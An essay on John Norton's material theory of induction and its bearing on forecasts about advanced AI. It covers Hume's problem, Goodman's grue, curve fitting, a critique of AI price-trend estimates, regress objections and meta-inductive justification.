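# John Norton's material theory of induction and predictions about advanced AI

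## Induction, Hume's problem and the lack of precedent for advanced AI

The material theory of induction is an account of what makes some inferences from evidence good and others bad. John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, set it out in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003). He holds that facts about the particular subject justify good inferences, and that no single rule of reasoning justifies them for every subject. The theory matters most when there is little past experience to go on, as with predictions about advanced AI, meaning future AI systems that would match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work.

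Norton trained as a chemical engineer, wrote a doctorate on the origins of Einstein's general theory of relativity, and has been at Pittsburgh since 1983. He followed the 2003 paper with two books. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he takes inferences one at a time and argues that facts warrant each one. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), he asks how the many inferences of a whole science support one another.

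An inductive inference is one whose premises support its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the example of inferring that a piece of bread will nourish us because similar-looking bread has done so in the past. In a deductive inference, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If all men are mortal, then some men are mortal, because of what "all" and "some" mean. Enumerative induction, the simplest inductive pattern, goes from "some A's are B" to "all A's are B". Norton observes that it almost never works. "Some men are mortal, so all men are mortal" seems fine, but "Some men are Greeks, so all men are Greeks" is absurd, even though it has the same form.

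### Hume's problem and the uniformity of nature

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed, and found nothing that does. His argument, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), is a dilemma. A demonstrative proof would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory, but one can clearly conceive of something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow and tastes of salt. An argument from experience would be circular, because it relies on the assumption that the future will conform to the past, which is the point in question. Hume wanted to know what reasoning lay behind learning from experience. He did not advise anyone to stop learning that way, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

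One response is to supply the premise that seems to be missing. In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill proposed that the course of nature is uniform, meaning that what happens once will happen again in sufficiently similar circumstances. Adding this principle as a premise turns an induction into a syllogism. Mill saw much of the difficulty himself. He thought the principle was itself an induction, and one of the last that people arrive at. He also conceded that nature is "infinitely various" as well as uniform. Nobody expects rain to fall on the same days next year as this year, and Europeans had seen only white swans until they met black ones. He therefore qualified the principle to say that what is true of one case is true of every other case that fits the right description, and that the hard part is finding that description.

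Norton considers that difficulty fatal because any description precise enough to apply has counterexamples. "What holds of every observed member of a class holds of the whole class" is precise, but black swans refute it. "Nature is uniform in some respects" is true, but it leaves open whether the colour of swans is one of them. Bertrand Russell later proposed five more definite postulates, one of which rules out action at a distance. Norton replies that if induction in general rested on that postulate, it would be impossible in any universe where bodies do act on one another at a distance. The postulate describes how one universe happens to work, so it cannot justify learning from experience in general.

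In a footnote, Mill came close to Norton's answer to Hume's problem. He wrote that an induction needs uniformity only in the class of phenomena it is about, not in all of nature. Inductions about the planets would stand even if wind and weather were pure chance. Mill still kept the general uniformity of nature as the ultimate premise of every induction, whereas Norton drops it and keeps only the particular uniformities.

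### Bismuth and wax

The 2003 paper starts from two inferences of the same form. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry texts routinely report an element's melting point from a few samples, but nobody should trust the conclusion about wax. Norton recalls Mill's remark that whoever could explain such a difference "has solved the problem of induction". Mill's own example contrasted a chemist's single report on a new substance, which people accept at once, with the countless recorded black crows, which would not outweigh one good witness to a grey crow.

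Norton's explanation is chemical. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no corresponding fact holds of them. The inference about bismuth is still inductive and could be wrong, since some elements, such as sulfur, exist in several forms with different melting points, but the general fact about elements makes it a good inference. The 2003 paper uses "material postulate" for a fact about a particular domain that licenses an inductive inference there. Norton's later books refer to facts that warrant inferences, and "warranting fact" is the plainer term.

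Norton calls an account a "formal theory of induction" if it holds that good inductions are good because they fit a universal rule or calculus. He includes Bayesian methods, which revise numerical degrees of belief by the rules of probability. A defender of enumerative induction might try to avoid relying on facts about chemistry by restricting the rule to uniform classes. But the defender then has to define "uniform" without mentioning bismuth, wax or any other particular thing, and Norton argues that the definition ends up meaning only "classes for which enumerative induction works".

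The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related problem famous with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time T, or if it is blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same pattern of inference therefore supports two conclusions, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, which disagree about every emerald first examined after T. W. V. O. Quine answered that green is a natural kind term and grue is not. Norton accepts the distinction but asks how anyone knows which kinds are natural. Scientists find out from the central terms of their current theories, so the answer depends on facts about a domain.

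This is why Norton says that all induction is local. The fact about elements supports inferences only about elements. Inferences in other domains depend on other facts, and no single fact supports them all. Norton still regards enumerative induction, Bayesian updating and other methods as good tools wherever the facts of a domain support their use. His theory is therefore not scepticism, and he distinguishes it from the view that anything goes in science. But he denies that any of these methods is the default. Someone who wants to assign a probability to a hypothesis must give a reason for thinking that probabilities suit that case. The facts that warrant inductions also need evidence, and a serious objection to the theory is that this chain of support may never end.

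The novelty of Norton's theory is disputed. In *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, McCaskey agrees that formal treatments have caused a great deal of trouble but faults Norton's history. He argues that non-formal accounts, including those of Aristotle, Francis Bacon and William Whewell, prevailed through antiquity and again from the Renaissance to the mid-1800s. Norton himself acknowledges many precursors, with Goodman's puzzle prominent among them. This dispute concerns credit for the idea and does not affect whether it is true. Norton's 2003 paper does not mention AI, and no published work seems to apply the theory to AI forecasts at any length. Any such application extends Norton's theory, and he is not responsible for its errors.

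### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them or more. The parameters start out random, and so does the output. To train a language model, a program feeds a stretch of text into the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes the changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training use examples of good answers, or rewards for success at a task, but they still work by small adjustments to the parameters. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, which is a large part of why they are hard to foresee.

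Loss is the number that measures the error; lower is better. In language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

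Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For standard language models, a rough rule is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known solutions, or bugs in real software with tests that pass only once the bugs are fixed. Training acts directly on loss, while researchers measure benchmark scores afterwards, so how closely the scores track loss is an empirical question.

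Benchmarks also raise the problem of the melting points. Inferring that a model can solve programming tasks in general because it solved the ones in a test is enumerative induction, and on Norton's account the form of an inference doesn't determine whether it is justified. The inference would be supported by the fact, if it is one, that systems which can do the tested tasks can generally do the others. "Programming task" seems more like "wax" than "bismuth", because it is a common name for a mixed group of things. Evidence could show otherwise, at least for some narrower class of tasks, but someone has to gather it.

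### Predicting without a close precedent

People often reason about AI from a precedent, a past case taken as a whole, such as electrification. The argument that advanced AI has no close precedent is roughly that earlier machines replaced muscle or took over particular kinds of mental work, such as arithmetic, while people went on doing the rest, including designing the next machine. Advanced AI would by definition do most intellectual work, including AI research, so it would help produce its successors. Its owners could also run many copies of a system once they had trained it. No earlier technology combined these features. Human beings are the only known case of general intellectual ability at that level, and they acquired it through evolution and upbringing, which have little in common with how AI systems are trained.

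The lack of precedent is a fairly strong argument against any simple comparison, but it proves less than it may seem to, because everything new lacks a precedent under some descriptions and has many under others. Advanced AI would be unprecedented as a substitute for researchers, but many earlier technologies have consumed electricity. This is Mill's difficulty about finding the right description, and Norton's treatment of it applies here too. An old case bears on a new one when some fact connects them in the respect that matters to the prediction.

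A shortage of past cases doesn't rule out prediction either. A single sample was enough for Mill's chemist. Norton also describes successful inferences to things that nobody had observed. Nineteenth-century astronomers found Neptune by using disturbances in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen body that could cause them. Their confidence came from Newton's theory of gravitation, so they didn't need a long record of planets discovered the same way. After physicists learned in the 1920s that the quantum properties of electrons determine the nature of the chemical elements, chemists had much firmer grounds for saying which gaps in the periodic table corresponded to undiscovered elements.

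Both examples set a high standard, because the astronomers had one of the best-supported theories in science. AI research has no theory of comparable standing. It has many rising curves, but a rising curve on its own is open to Goodman's trick. Every measurement so far fits "performance improves with more training compute", but also fits "performance improves with more training compute in systems that engineers finish before 2030, and in none after". Hardly anyone would take the second seriously as it stands, but a reason for preferring the first must come from outside the curve.

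If no past case will serve, other kinds of facts could still license a prediction about advanced AI. Physics limits what any computer can do with a given amount of energy. Theorems of computer science hold for every possible program. Researchers have measured how loss falls as training compute grows, and economists keep records of investment and of how quickly firms adopt new tools. These facts differ greatly in how well evidence supports them and in how much they settle. The laws of thermodynamics are about as secure as anything in science, but they put almost no limits on when events in AI will happen. A curve fitted to recent training runs is much more relevant to the next few years, but it may hold only over the measured range. A forecast that AI systems will do most scientific research within ten years would have to draw on several of these facts, and it would be no more secure than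 the weakest fact it needed.

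## How a background fact licenses an inference

On Norton's account, the fact that licenses an inference determines its strength. The main illustration in *The Material Theory of Induction* is Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie found that the crystals in a few tiny samples of radium chloride had the same form as those of barium chloride, and concluded that all radium chloride crystallises that way.

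The warranting fact is that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy, who worked nearly a century before Curie, held that this was true without exception. If he had been right, one sample would have proved Curie's conclusion deductively. But chemists later found substances that crystallise in more than one form, so Curie's inference carried a small risk of being wrong. A different temperature or an impurity might have produced other crystals.

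The fact also determines which features of the evidence to generalise. Curie's crystals were in Paris, but nobody would infer that all radium chloride is in Paris. Crystallography gives a reason to generalise a crystal's form but not its location.

### Why a rule cannot both be universal and work

Norton's main argument against formal theories of induction is that a rule can apply everywhere or work reliably, but not both. One popular rule is that a theory gains support when its predictions come true. Suppose a surveyor measures the angles of a triangle and finds that they add up to 180°. Euclid's geometry predicts this, so it gains support. But the combined theory "Euclid's geometry is true and so is Freud's psychology" predicts it too, so the rule also counts the measurement as support for the combined theory, even though it is no evidence for Freud's psychology.

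The obvious repair is to require that the parts of a theory bear on one another, and whether they do is a question of fact. If space has the same curvature everywhere, the triangle supports Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, because one triangle is then enough to determine the geometry of the whole. That condition is a claim about space, so it doesn't help with inferences in psychology.

Norton finds the same pattern in other repairs. One is to count a successful test as strong evidence only if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. For example, if a lamp works again after someone replaces the bulb, the old bulb was very probably dead, because a new bulb rarely fixes any other fault. This reasoning is good, but it depends on what people know about lamps.

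In *Author's responses*, Norton (2021) describes how defenders of a rule keep meeting counterexamples and adding clauses to exclude them. Each clause brings in more background facts, until the facts alone license the inference. To avoid this, the philosopher Alan Baker has proposed keeping the simple rule as a default and setting it aside when there is reason to. Norton replies that a sensible default has to be right most of the time, and enumerative induction almost never is. It looks reliable only because philosophers choose examples like green emeralds.

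A survey of failed rules can't prove that every rule will fail. Reiss makes this point in *What Are the Drivers of Induction* (2019), even though he agrees with Norton that formal theories fail. Norton also has a more general argument, which I think is stronger.

For any inductive rule, one can describe a world in which it regularly fails, so its success in our world depends on what our world is like. This argument leaves open how broad the relevant facts may be. A fact that held across most of science would license a nearly universal rule, but nobody has found one precise enough to use.

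### Fitting a curve to data

Scientists with a handful of data points usually prefer a straight line to a more complicated curve that fits about as well, because the line is simpler. Norton argues that simplicity is a guide only if the variables and the family of curves suit the process. The distance a dropped stone has fallen makes a curved graph when plotted against time and a straight one when plotted against the square of time, so the same law looks simple or complicated depending on the axis. Astronomers choose to plot the positions of planets against time because of what they already know about planets.

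Suppose some quantity measures 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. Two curves pass exactly through all three points:

y = 1 + t/2 + t²/2

y = 2ᵗ

The two curves predict 7 and 8 for year 3, which would be hard to tell apart with imperfect measurements, but 56 and 1,024 for year 10. The first curve is simpler by the usual ranking of polynomials, since the second has infinitely many terms when written as a polynomial. But if the numbers are sizes of a bacterial colony with plenty of food, the second is the better choice, because every bacterium divides and so growth is proportional to the colony's size. If the same three numbers are positions of a steadily accelerating car, the first is better.

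Many graphs of AI progress have a logarithmic axis, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. Extending that line looks like the simplest forecast partly because of the choice of axis. A forecaster who extends it needs a reason to think that growth will stay proportional to the level already reached.

Some statistical formulas seem to reward simplicity in general. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra adjustable parameter. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that the formula depends on strong background assumptions that have nothing to do with simplicity.

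### Moving the risk from a rule to a fact

Before Antoine Lavoisier and others established modern chemistry in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they could infer far more from the same measurements and interpret failures better. Many attempts to turn lead into gold had failed, as had many attempts to make organic matter from inorganic matter. The inference "every attempt has failed, so every attempt will fail" has the same form in both cases, but chemistry supported this conclusion only for gold. Norton points out that the chemists became better at induction by learning facts, without acquiring a new rule of inference.

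Basing inferences on background facts gives Norton a strategy for controlling inductive risk, the danger of accepting a conclusion that turns out to be false. If an inference depends on a general rule, judging the risk requires knowing how reliable the rule is overall, and hardly anyone could say how often inferences from "some" to "all" succeed across every subject. If it depends on a fact about elements, the risk remains, but chemists can investigate it by testing more elements.

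In the limiting case, the fact and the evidence together entail the conclusion. Norton's example is Newton's argument that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Suppose that the Sun attracts a planet with a force proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance between them. For a nearly circular orbit, the angle between the planet's closest point to the Sun and its next farthest point is

180° / √(3 − n)

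If n is 2, the angle is exactly 180°, so the planet returns to its closest point after one full turn and the orbit keeps its orientation. If n were 2.01, the closest point would move forward by about 1.8° on every orbit, and after a hundred orbits it would be on the other side of the Sun. Astronomers saw that the orbits stayed almost fixed, so n had to be 2, or extremely close to it.

Given Newton's mechanics, this last step involves no inductive risk. Newton had already taken the risk when he accepted the mechanics, which turned out to be slightly wrong. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts over time, and the pull of the other planets does not explain a tiny part of that shift, but Einstein's theory of gravitation does. A valid deduction is no safer than its premises, so a forecast presented as a calculation can be as risky as one presented as a guess.

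### Facts that the reasoner does not know

Norton holds that a true warranting fact makes an inference good whether or not the reasoner knows the fact, much as someone can make a valid deduction without having studied logic. If the supposed fact is false, the inference is not licensed, however sensible it seemed. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies because its molecules vibrate, like a violin string producing harmonics. The comparison was reasonable at the time, but the frequencies come from electrons jumping between energy levels, so Norton classes the inference as a fallacy.

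Norton distinguishes the question of which inductive inferences are good from the question of how anyone can know that a particular inference is good. His earlier writing conflated the two. In his view, an inductive inference is good if a true fact warrants it, and someone can know that it is good by establishing that the fact is true.

Forecasters can't tell whether an inference is licensed by examining their own reasoning alone. A forecaster can reason carefully from accurate data and still have no licence for the conclusion, because the background assumption connecting the two is false. Someone who merely extends a trend line may have a licence by luck if the required assumption happens to be true. A successful forecast doesn't show that the inference was licensed either, since an unlicensed inference sometimes has a true conclusion.

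Norton allows scientists to make an inference before they know the fact that would warrant it, by assuming that fact as a provisional hypothesis. They then take on what he calls an "evidential debt", which means that later work has to support the hypothesis. A laboratory experiment might do that within months. Someone forecasting AI ten years ahead often has to advise people long before the ten years are up, and the honest course is to state the hypothesis along with the forecast and say that it still needs support.

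### A test for forecasts about AI

Applied to a forecast about AI, the theory suggests four questions:

1. What is the evidence?
2. What fact connects the evidence to the prediction?
3. What supports that fact?
4. Does the fact reach the future case?

The fourth question is separate because a fact can be very well supported and still hold only over a limited range. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight on it only up to a certain weight.

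One forecast is that AI is getting cheaper so fast that it will soon do most office work at trivial cost. The usual evidence is the price per token, which has fallen steeply by most measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reviews earlier estimates. Cottier and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of between 5 and 10.

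Zhu joined 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and fitted the equation

log p = α + βθ + δₜ + ε

Here p is a model's price per token, θ is its estimated capability, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The term δₜ is a shift common to all models in month t, so changes in δₜ measure changes in the price of a given level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 that price fell by about 40% a year, while the posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the 40% decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones and cost about the same.

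The connecting fact is harder to find. Buyers want finished tasks, and a task costs the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If the price falls by 40% while the number of tokens rises by two-thirds, the cost doesn't change. Such a rise is quite possible because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The forecast therefore needs a fact about tokens per task as well as one about prices.

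The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that reasoning models had caused buyers' prices to stagnate even though tokens were cheaper. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in a November revision because the data did not establish it. The revised estimates, converted here from logarithms to percentages, are:

| Price, adjusted for capability | Months covered | Change per year | 95% interval |
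|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | −59% to −10% |
| Per task, all months pooled | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Per task, 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Per task, 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The per-task estimates change sign with the window, but this doesn't show that the true trend changed direction. All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change. The data are inconclusive mainly because the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman estimated that the cost of completing a task by the cheapest available route has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data can't be used to test that estimate because they cover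 only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

The evidence that the price per token is falling steadily is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline. The new models in those months included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. A few product launches produced most of the trend, and whether it continues depends on more launches like them.

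The capability scale raises the same problem as curve fitting. Six of the benchmarks behind it may be unreliable, possibly because some models saw the questions during training. Leaving out these six benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the spacing between them, which reduces the estimated fall from about 53% a year to about 30% under one standard correction for measurement error. Nobody has an independent way to find the correct spacing.

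Suppose a task costs $10 now. If Zhu's per-token rate applied to it for two more years, it would then cost about $3.60, or between $1.70 and $8 across the 95% interval. At Emberson and Roodman's rate, it would cost about six cents. These estimates all assume that the rates continue, but Zhu says that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period supports no forecast of later rates. Developers may also be selling below cost, which they could not do indefinitely. The estimates also leave out work that no present model can do, which is much of what the forecast is about. A better case for cheap AI would start from facts about what makes it cheap, such as the cost of chips and the efficiency of the software.

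### Whether norms license inferences too

The most direct objection to Norton is that facts are not enough. Steel (2005) argues in *The Facts of the Matter* that the central disputes about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims. He is sympathetic to the idea that different methods suit different cases, but he thinks it needs an explanation of how features of a case determine which aims and standards to adopt.

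Reiss illustrates the point with a dispute in statistics. A scientist has 100 independent measurements with an average of 0.2, and wants to know whether the true average differs from zero. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of 0.1, so the result is two standard errors from zero, just past the usual cutoff of 1.96. But suppose the scientist had planned to take another 100 measurements if the first 100 fell short. That plan gives two chances for a false alarm. A classical statistician, who wants false alarms in at most 5% of such studies, would raise the cutoff to about 2.18, and the result would fall short. For a Bayesian, the plan makes no difference, because only the probability of the actual measurements under each hypothesis matters. The two statisticians therefore disagree about what to infer from the same measurements.

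Norton replies that the two statisticians have not agreed on all the relevant facts. Each method needs facts that justify its use in that case, and without them neither statistician is entitled to an answer. This is a good reply when the dispute is about whether a method applies, but it is less convincing when the facts allow both calculations. One statistician may want a procedure that seldom misleads over many uses, while the other wants to know how strongly these measurements bear on the hypothesis, and no fact about the measurements determines which of these to want.

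Norton's best answer draws on his view that purposes select the inferences that interest us without making them any better or worse. On that view, the statisticians are answering different questions, and the facts settle each one. Steel is still right that something other than facts determines the question, so a forecaster should say which question a forecast answers.

Zhu's index is an example. After seeing the figures for August 2026, Zhu overruled an earlier decision and ended the main period in July. Including August would have raised the estimated fall from 40% to 52% a year. Zhu left it out because the August prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archives, and because the median change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. These facts are a good reason to leave August out. Many researchers hold that nobody should change an analysis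 after seeing the results. That norm has a factual basis too, since people who choose after looking can usually find a plausible reason for the choice they prefer.

Reiss accepts that facts license inferences but thinks six other things do too: theories, idealisations, purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms. His case for theories comes from economics. In the 1940s Tjalling Koopmans criticised Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell for studying business cycles by collecting data without a theory. Economists needed a theory to select and interpret the data, but they had none that was widely accepted. AI forecasters are in much the same position. Norton's answer is that a theory licenses inferences if it is true, and that an unproven theory is a provisional hypothesis that still needs support. This is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between unproven theories.

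Idealisations are assumptions that people know to be false but find useful. Reiss borrows an example from the statistician David Freedman, in which probation officers issue 17 citations in 100 cases. If the cases are independent, the standard error of that rate is 3.8 percentage points. If one citation makes the next more likely, it could be 5.8 points, which is enough to make a statistically significant difference insignificant. Neither model is exactly true. Norton replies that a false assumption can be used as long as its falsity doesn't affect the inference. Cosmologists can assume that matter is spread evenly when they calculate how hot the universe used to be, but not when they study how galaxies formed, because galaxies grew out of the unevenness. So the licence comes from the fact that the error is harmless in the case at hand. This answer is satisfactory in principle, but nobody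 has shown that the error is harmless in Freedman's example.

The argument about ethics goes back to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists must weigh the consequences of error when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that destroyed the planet. Norton says that nuclear physics alone determined how strong the evidence on that question was, and that alarm about the possibility properly affected what people did. Reiss objects that scientists often have to give a verdict, and that any threshold for giving one, such as tolerating 5% false positives, reflects a view about which mistakes are worse.

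Both points seem correct. A forecaster who announces that AI will or will not be dangerous by some date has applied a threshold for how much support is enough, and other people may reasonably want a different one. The forecaster can avoid much of this problem by reporting how well the facts support the prediction and letting whoever has to act set the threshold. This leaves open whether the report should give a probability.

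## Whether the chain of supporting facts ends

The inference about bismuth relies on the fact that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. Chemists learned that fact by induction from earlier measurements, so on Norton's theory some other fact must have warranted that induction, and the same question arises for that fact. The chain could go on forever, loop back on itself, or stop at a claim that nobody has supported. This resembles Hume's problem, and in *The Material Theory of Induction* Norton grants that there is "something like a regress" that he should address.

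In 2003 Norton said little about where the chain of supporting facts ends. He suggested that it might stop at "brute facts of experience", and claimed only that nobody had shown its ending to be a problem. In 2010 two philosophers tried to show that it is a problem.

### The first generalisation

John Worrall, whom Norton quotes at length, objected that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". Brute facts are presumably about single things, such as one sample that melted at 271°C. But the facts that warrant inductions include general ones, like the fact about elements. However far back the chain goes, someone must have made a first generalisation from particular facts, and Norton had not explained what justified it.

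Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, put the difficulty in terms of knowledge. Norton had written that to learn a fact by induction "we must already know a fact", the one that warrants the induction. Kelly asks what people knew just before they gained their first piece of inductive knowledge. They knew what they had observed, what followed from it deductively, and whatever anyone can know without experience. To learn more, they needed to know a warranting fact. More observations would not be enough, because the warranting fact has to support conclusions that go beyond what has been observed. As an empiricist, Norton can't say that the fact is innate or that pure reason reveals it. People couldn't have learned it by induction either, because they had no inductive knowledge yet. It seems to follow that inductive knowledge could never have started.

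Kelly still finds the theory attractive as a description of science, and he doesn't think a good theory of induction has to answer Hume. He questions whether induction is local at every level. Everyone agrees that readers should trust *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what they know about the two papers. A traditional philosopher of induction would add that a more general norm must explain why that knowledge matters.

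### How scientists discharge a provisional hypothesis

Norton's main reply is that a provisional hypothesis can warrant Worrall's first generalisation, because the hypothesis can be far more general than anything observed so far. If scientists later fail to find support for it, they must give up the inference. Norton compares using such a hypothesis to a proof by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes something to see what follows and need not believe it.

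For example, astronomers have a finite list of observed positions of Venus, and infinitely many curves fit them. If the Sun's attraction weakens with the square of distance, planets move in ellipses, so astronomers can fit an ellipse and infer the rest of the orbit. They then need support for the inverse-square law. Newton's argument from the steady orientation of the orbits provides some, but it relies on the shape of the orbits, which astronomers were using the law to help establish.

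Kepler's third law offers another route. It states that the square of the time T that a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its distance r. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the Sun is

a = 4π²r / T²

Since T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². This calculation compares different planets and doesn't depend on the ellipse that astronomers fitted to Venus, so it gives the hypothesis support that the original inference did not assume.

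A hypothesis can warrant predictions without being exactly true. Alexander Jackson objected that if the facts that warrant an inference must be true, eighteenth-century predictions from Newton's laws had no proper warrant. Norton answers that Einstein's theory yields Newton's results wherever gravity is weak, and that the eighteenth-century predictions concerned only such cases.

### Support that runs in both directions

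Kelly's and Worrall's objections are strongest if support works like a tower, with each claim resting only on claims closer to observation. Norton thinks support in science is more like an arch, in which each side would fall without the other. For example, given the planets' observed positions, the inverse-square law and the elliptical orbits support each other.

In some of these arches both sides are deductions, which puzzled the philosopher Raphael Scholl. Norton admits in *Book Forum* (2026) that it once bothered him too. He explains that the observations do not entail both claims together, so accepting the pair based on the observations is still an induction.

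Norton's larger example is the conservation of energy, which is why physicists reject every design for a perpetual motion machine. In a lecture in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries. In each case he found that when one process lost some capacity for work, another gained it. The lecture rested on many experiments, including James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Physicists later found that conservation of energy follows from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. Einstein's E = mc² then merged it with the conservation of mass, for which chemists had their own evidence. The support for energy conservation is therefore spread across physics and chemistry, and tracing it does not lead to one supreme principle.

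The chain of supporting facts does pass through circles. Norton argues that a circle is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the claims in it undetermined. Rules used to justify themselves leave their claims undetermined. Wesley Salmon imagined a crystal gazer who consults his crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. Igor Douven imagined scientists who always infer the worst explanation. Their theories keep failing, and the worst explanation of this is that their method is reliable, so they conclude that it is. If a rule could justify itself, both of these methods would be justified. Circles of facts are more constrained, according to Norton, because a mistake tends to cause a contradiction elsewhere in the science, and further evidence eventually favours one of any two competing theories.

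This answers the objections that support can't begin and that the chain of supporting facts must go on forever. It doesn't refute a determined sceptic, who can apply Goodman's trick to two claims that support each other. For example, the claims that planets move in ellipses only until 2030 and that the inverse-square law holds only until then support each other as well as the usual claims, which have no end date. Astronomers reject them because nothing in physics singles out that date. But the evidence for the rest of physics also comes from the past, so the sceptic can add the same date to every physical law. Norton shows that someone who already accepts a good deal of science can justify particular inductions by appealing to more science. This doesn't help someone who accepts no science, but that person would have little use for forecasts anyway.

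### Logic and belief

Norton also objects to how Kelly posed the problem. In his view, the material theory is about which propositions support which, and Kelly turned it into a story about what the first reasoners knew. The theory, Norton writes, does not have to account for the thoughts of "a primitive Adam when he first stumbles out of his cave". There is also no reason to think that our ancestors ever knew many particular facts and no general ones. Norton now regrets including his own speculation about primitive minds in his 2014 reply to Kelly.

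This is a fair reply, although it narrows what the theory explains. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, argues that Norton treats two theories as one and that neither solves Hume's problem. According to one of them, facts license an induction even if nobody knows them. Skeels objects that a defender of universal rules could then say the same, since facts might equally license "some A's are B, so all A's are B". Skeels also objects that this theory leaves people without guidance. Someone who can't tell whether the licensing fact is true faces what Skeels calls "Norton's Decision", the choice between making an inference without recognising it as justified and making none.

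On the other theory, knowledge of the fact licenses the induction, and people have that knowledge because their beliefs fit together. Skeels replies that beliefs fit together partly by supporting one another inductively, so induction is again used to justify induction. He allows that beliefs may support one another in a circle, but he argues that applying a rule is an action and can't be part of one.

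Norton dismisses the knowledge version as Skeels's invention. Two of the objections are weak. A defender of universal rules can't simply use Norton's answer, because no fact makes the rule reliable for every A and B. The argument about circles assumes that every inference applies a rule, which Norton denies. But Norton's Decision is a real difficulty for anyone who has to act. Norton can reply, perhaps rightly, that it belongs to the theory of knowledge rather than logic, but a government deciding whether to prepare for advanced AI has to rely on what people know.

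### Judging methods by their record

Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn claim that the uniformities behind material inductions become "unavoidably more and more general". A chain of this kind might run from bismuth to elements, chemical substances, natural kinds, and finally the uniformity of nature. Norton replies that he never proposed such chains and that his critics overlooked his 2014 paper, which rejected the ordering by generality. The history of energy conservation supports him, since Joule's experiments on a few specific processes helped to support a law about all processes.

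Schurz's rival defence of induction distinguishes object-induction, which generalises about events, from meta-induction, which generalises about methods of prediction. *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) sets out the defence in two steps. The first is a mathematical proof that meta-induction is an optimal way to predict. The second uses meta-induction to justify object-induction, on the grounds that object-induction has predicted better than its rivals so far.

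The mathematics comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. Several methods make a prediction in every round, and the meta-inductivist, who can see the predictions and past scores, predicts a weighted average of them. In one standard scheme, the weight of method i is proportional to

exp(−ηLᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the total error of the method so far, and η controls how strongly past errors count. If η is 0.5, a method with a total error of 4 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a total error of 10. Suppose that the error in each round lies between 0 and 1, and that averaging predictions never gives a larger error than the average of their separate errors. With a suitable η, the meta-inductivist's total error after n rounds exceeds that of the best of N methods by at most

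√(n ln N / 2)

For four methods, the bound is about 26 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.026 per round. Over 100,000 rounds, it is less than 0.003 per round. The proof assumes nothing about the uniformity of nature, and the bound holds even if the world is arranged to mislead.

Hans Reichenbach had earlier tried to show that induction is the best bet, but his argument faced the objection that, for any method, one can describe a world in which another does better. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, avoids this problem by comparing only methods whose predictions are accessible. If a clairvoyant could foresee events, the meta-inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's record and start to imitate it.

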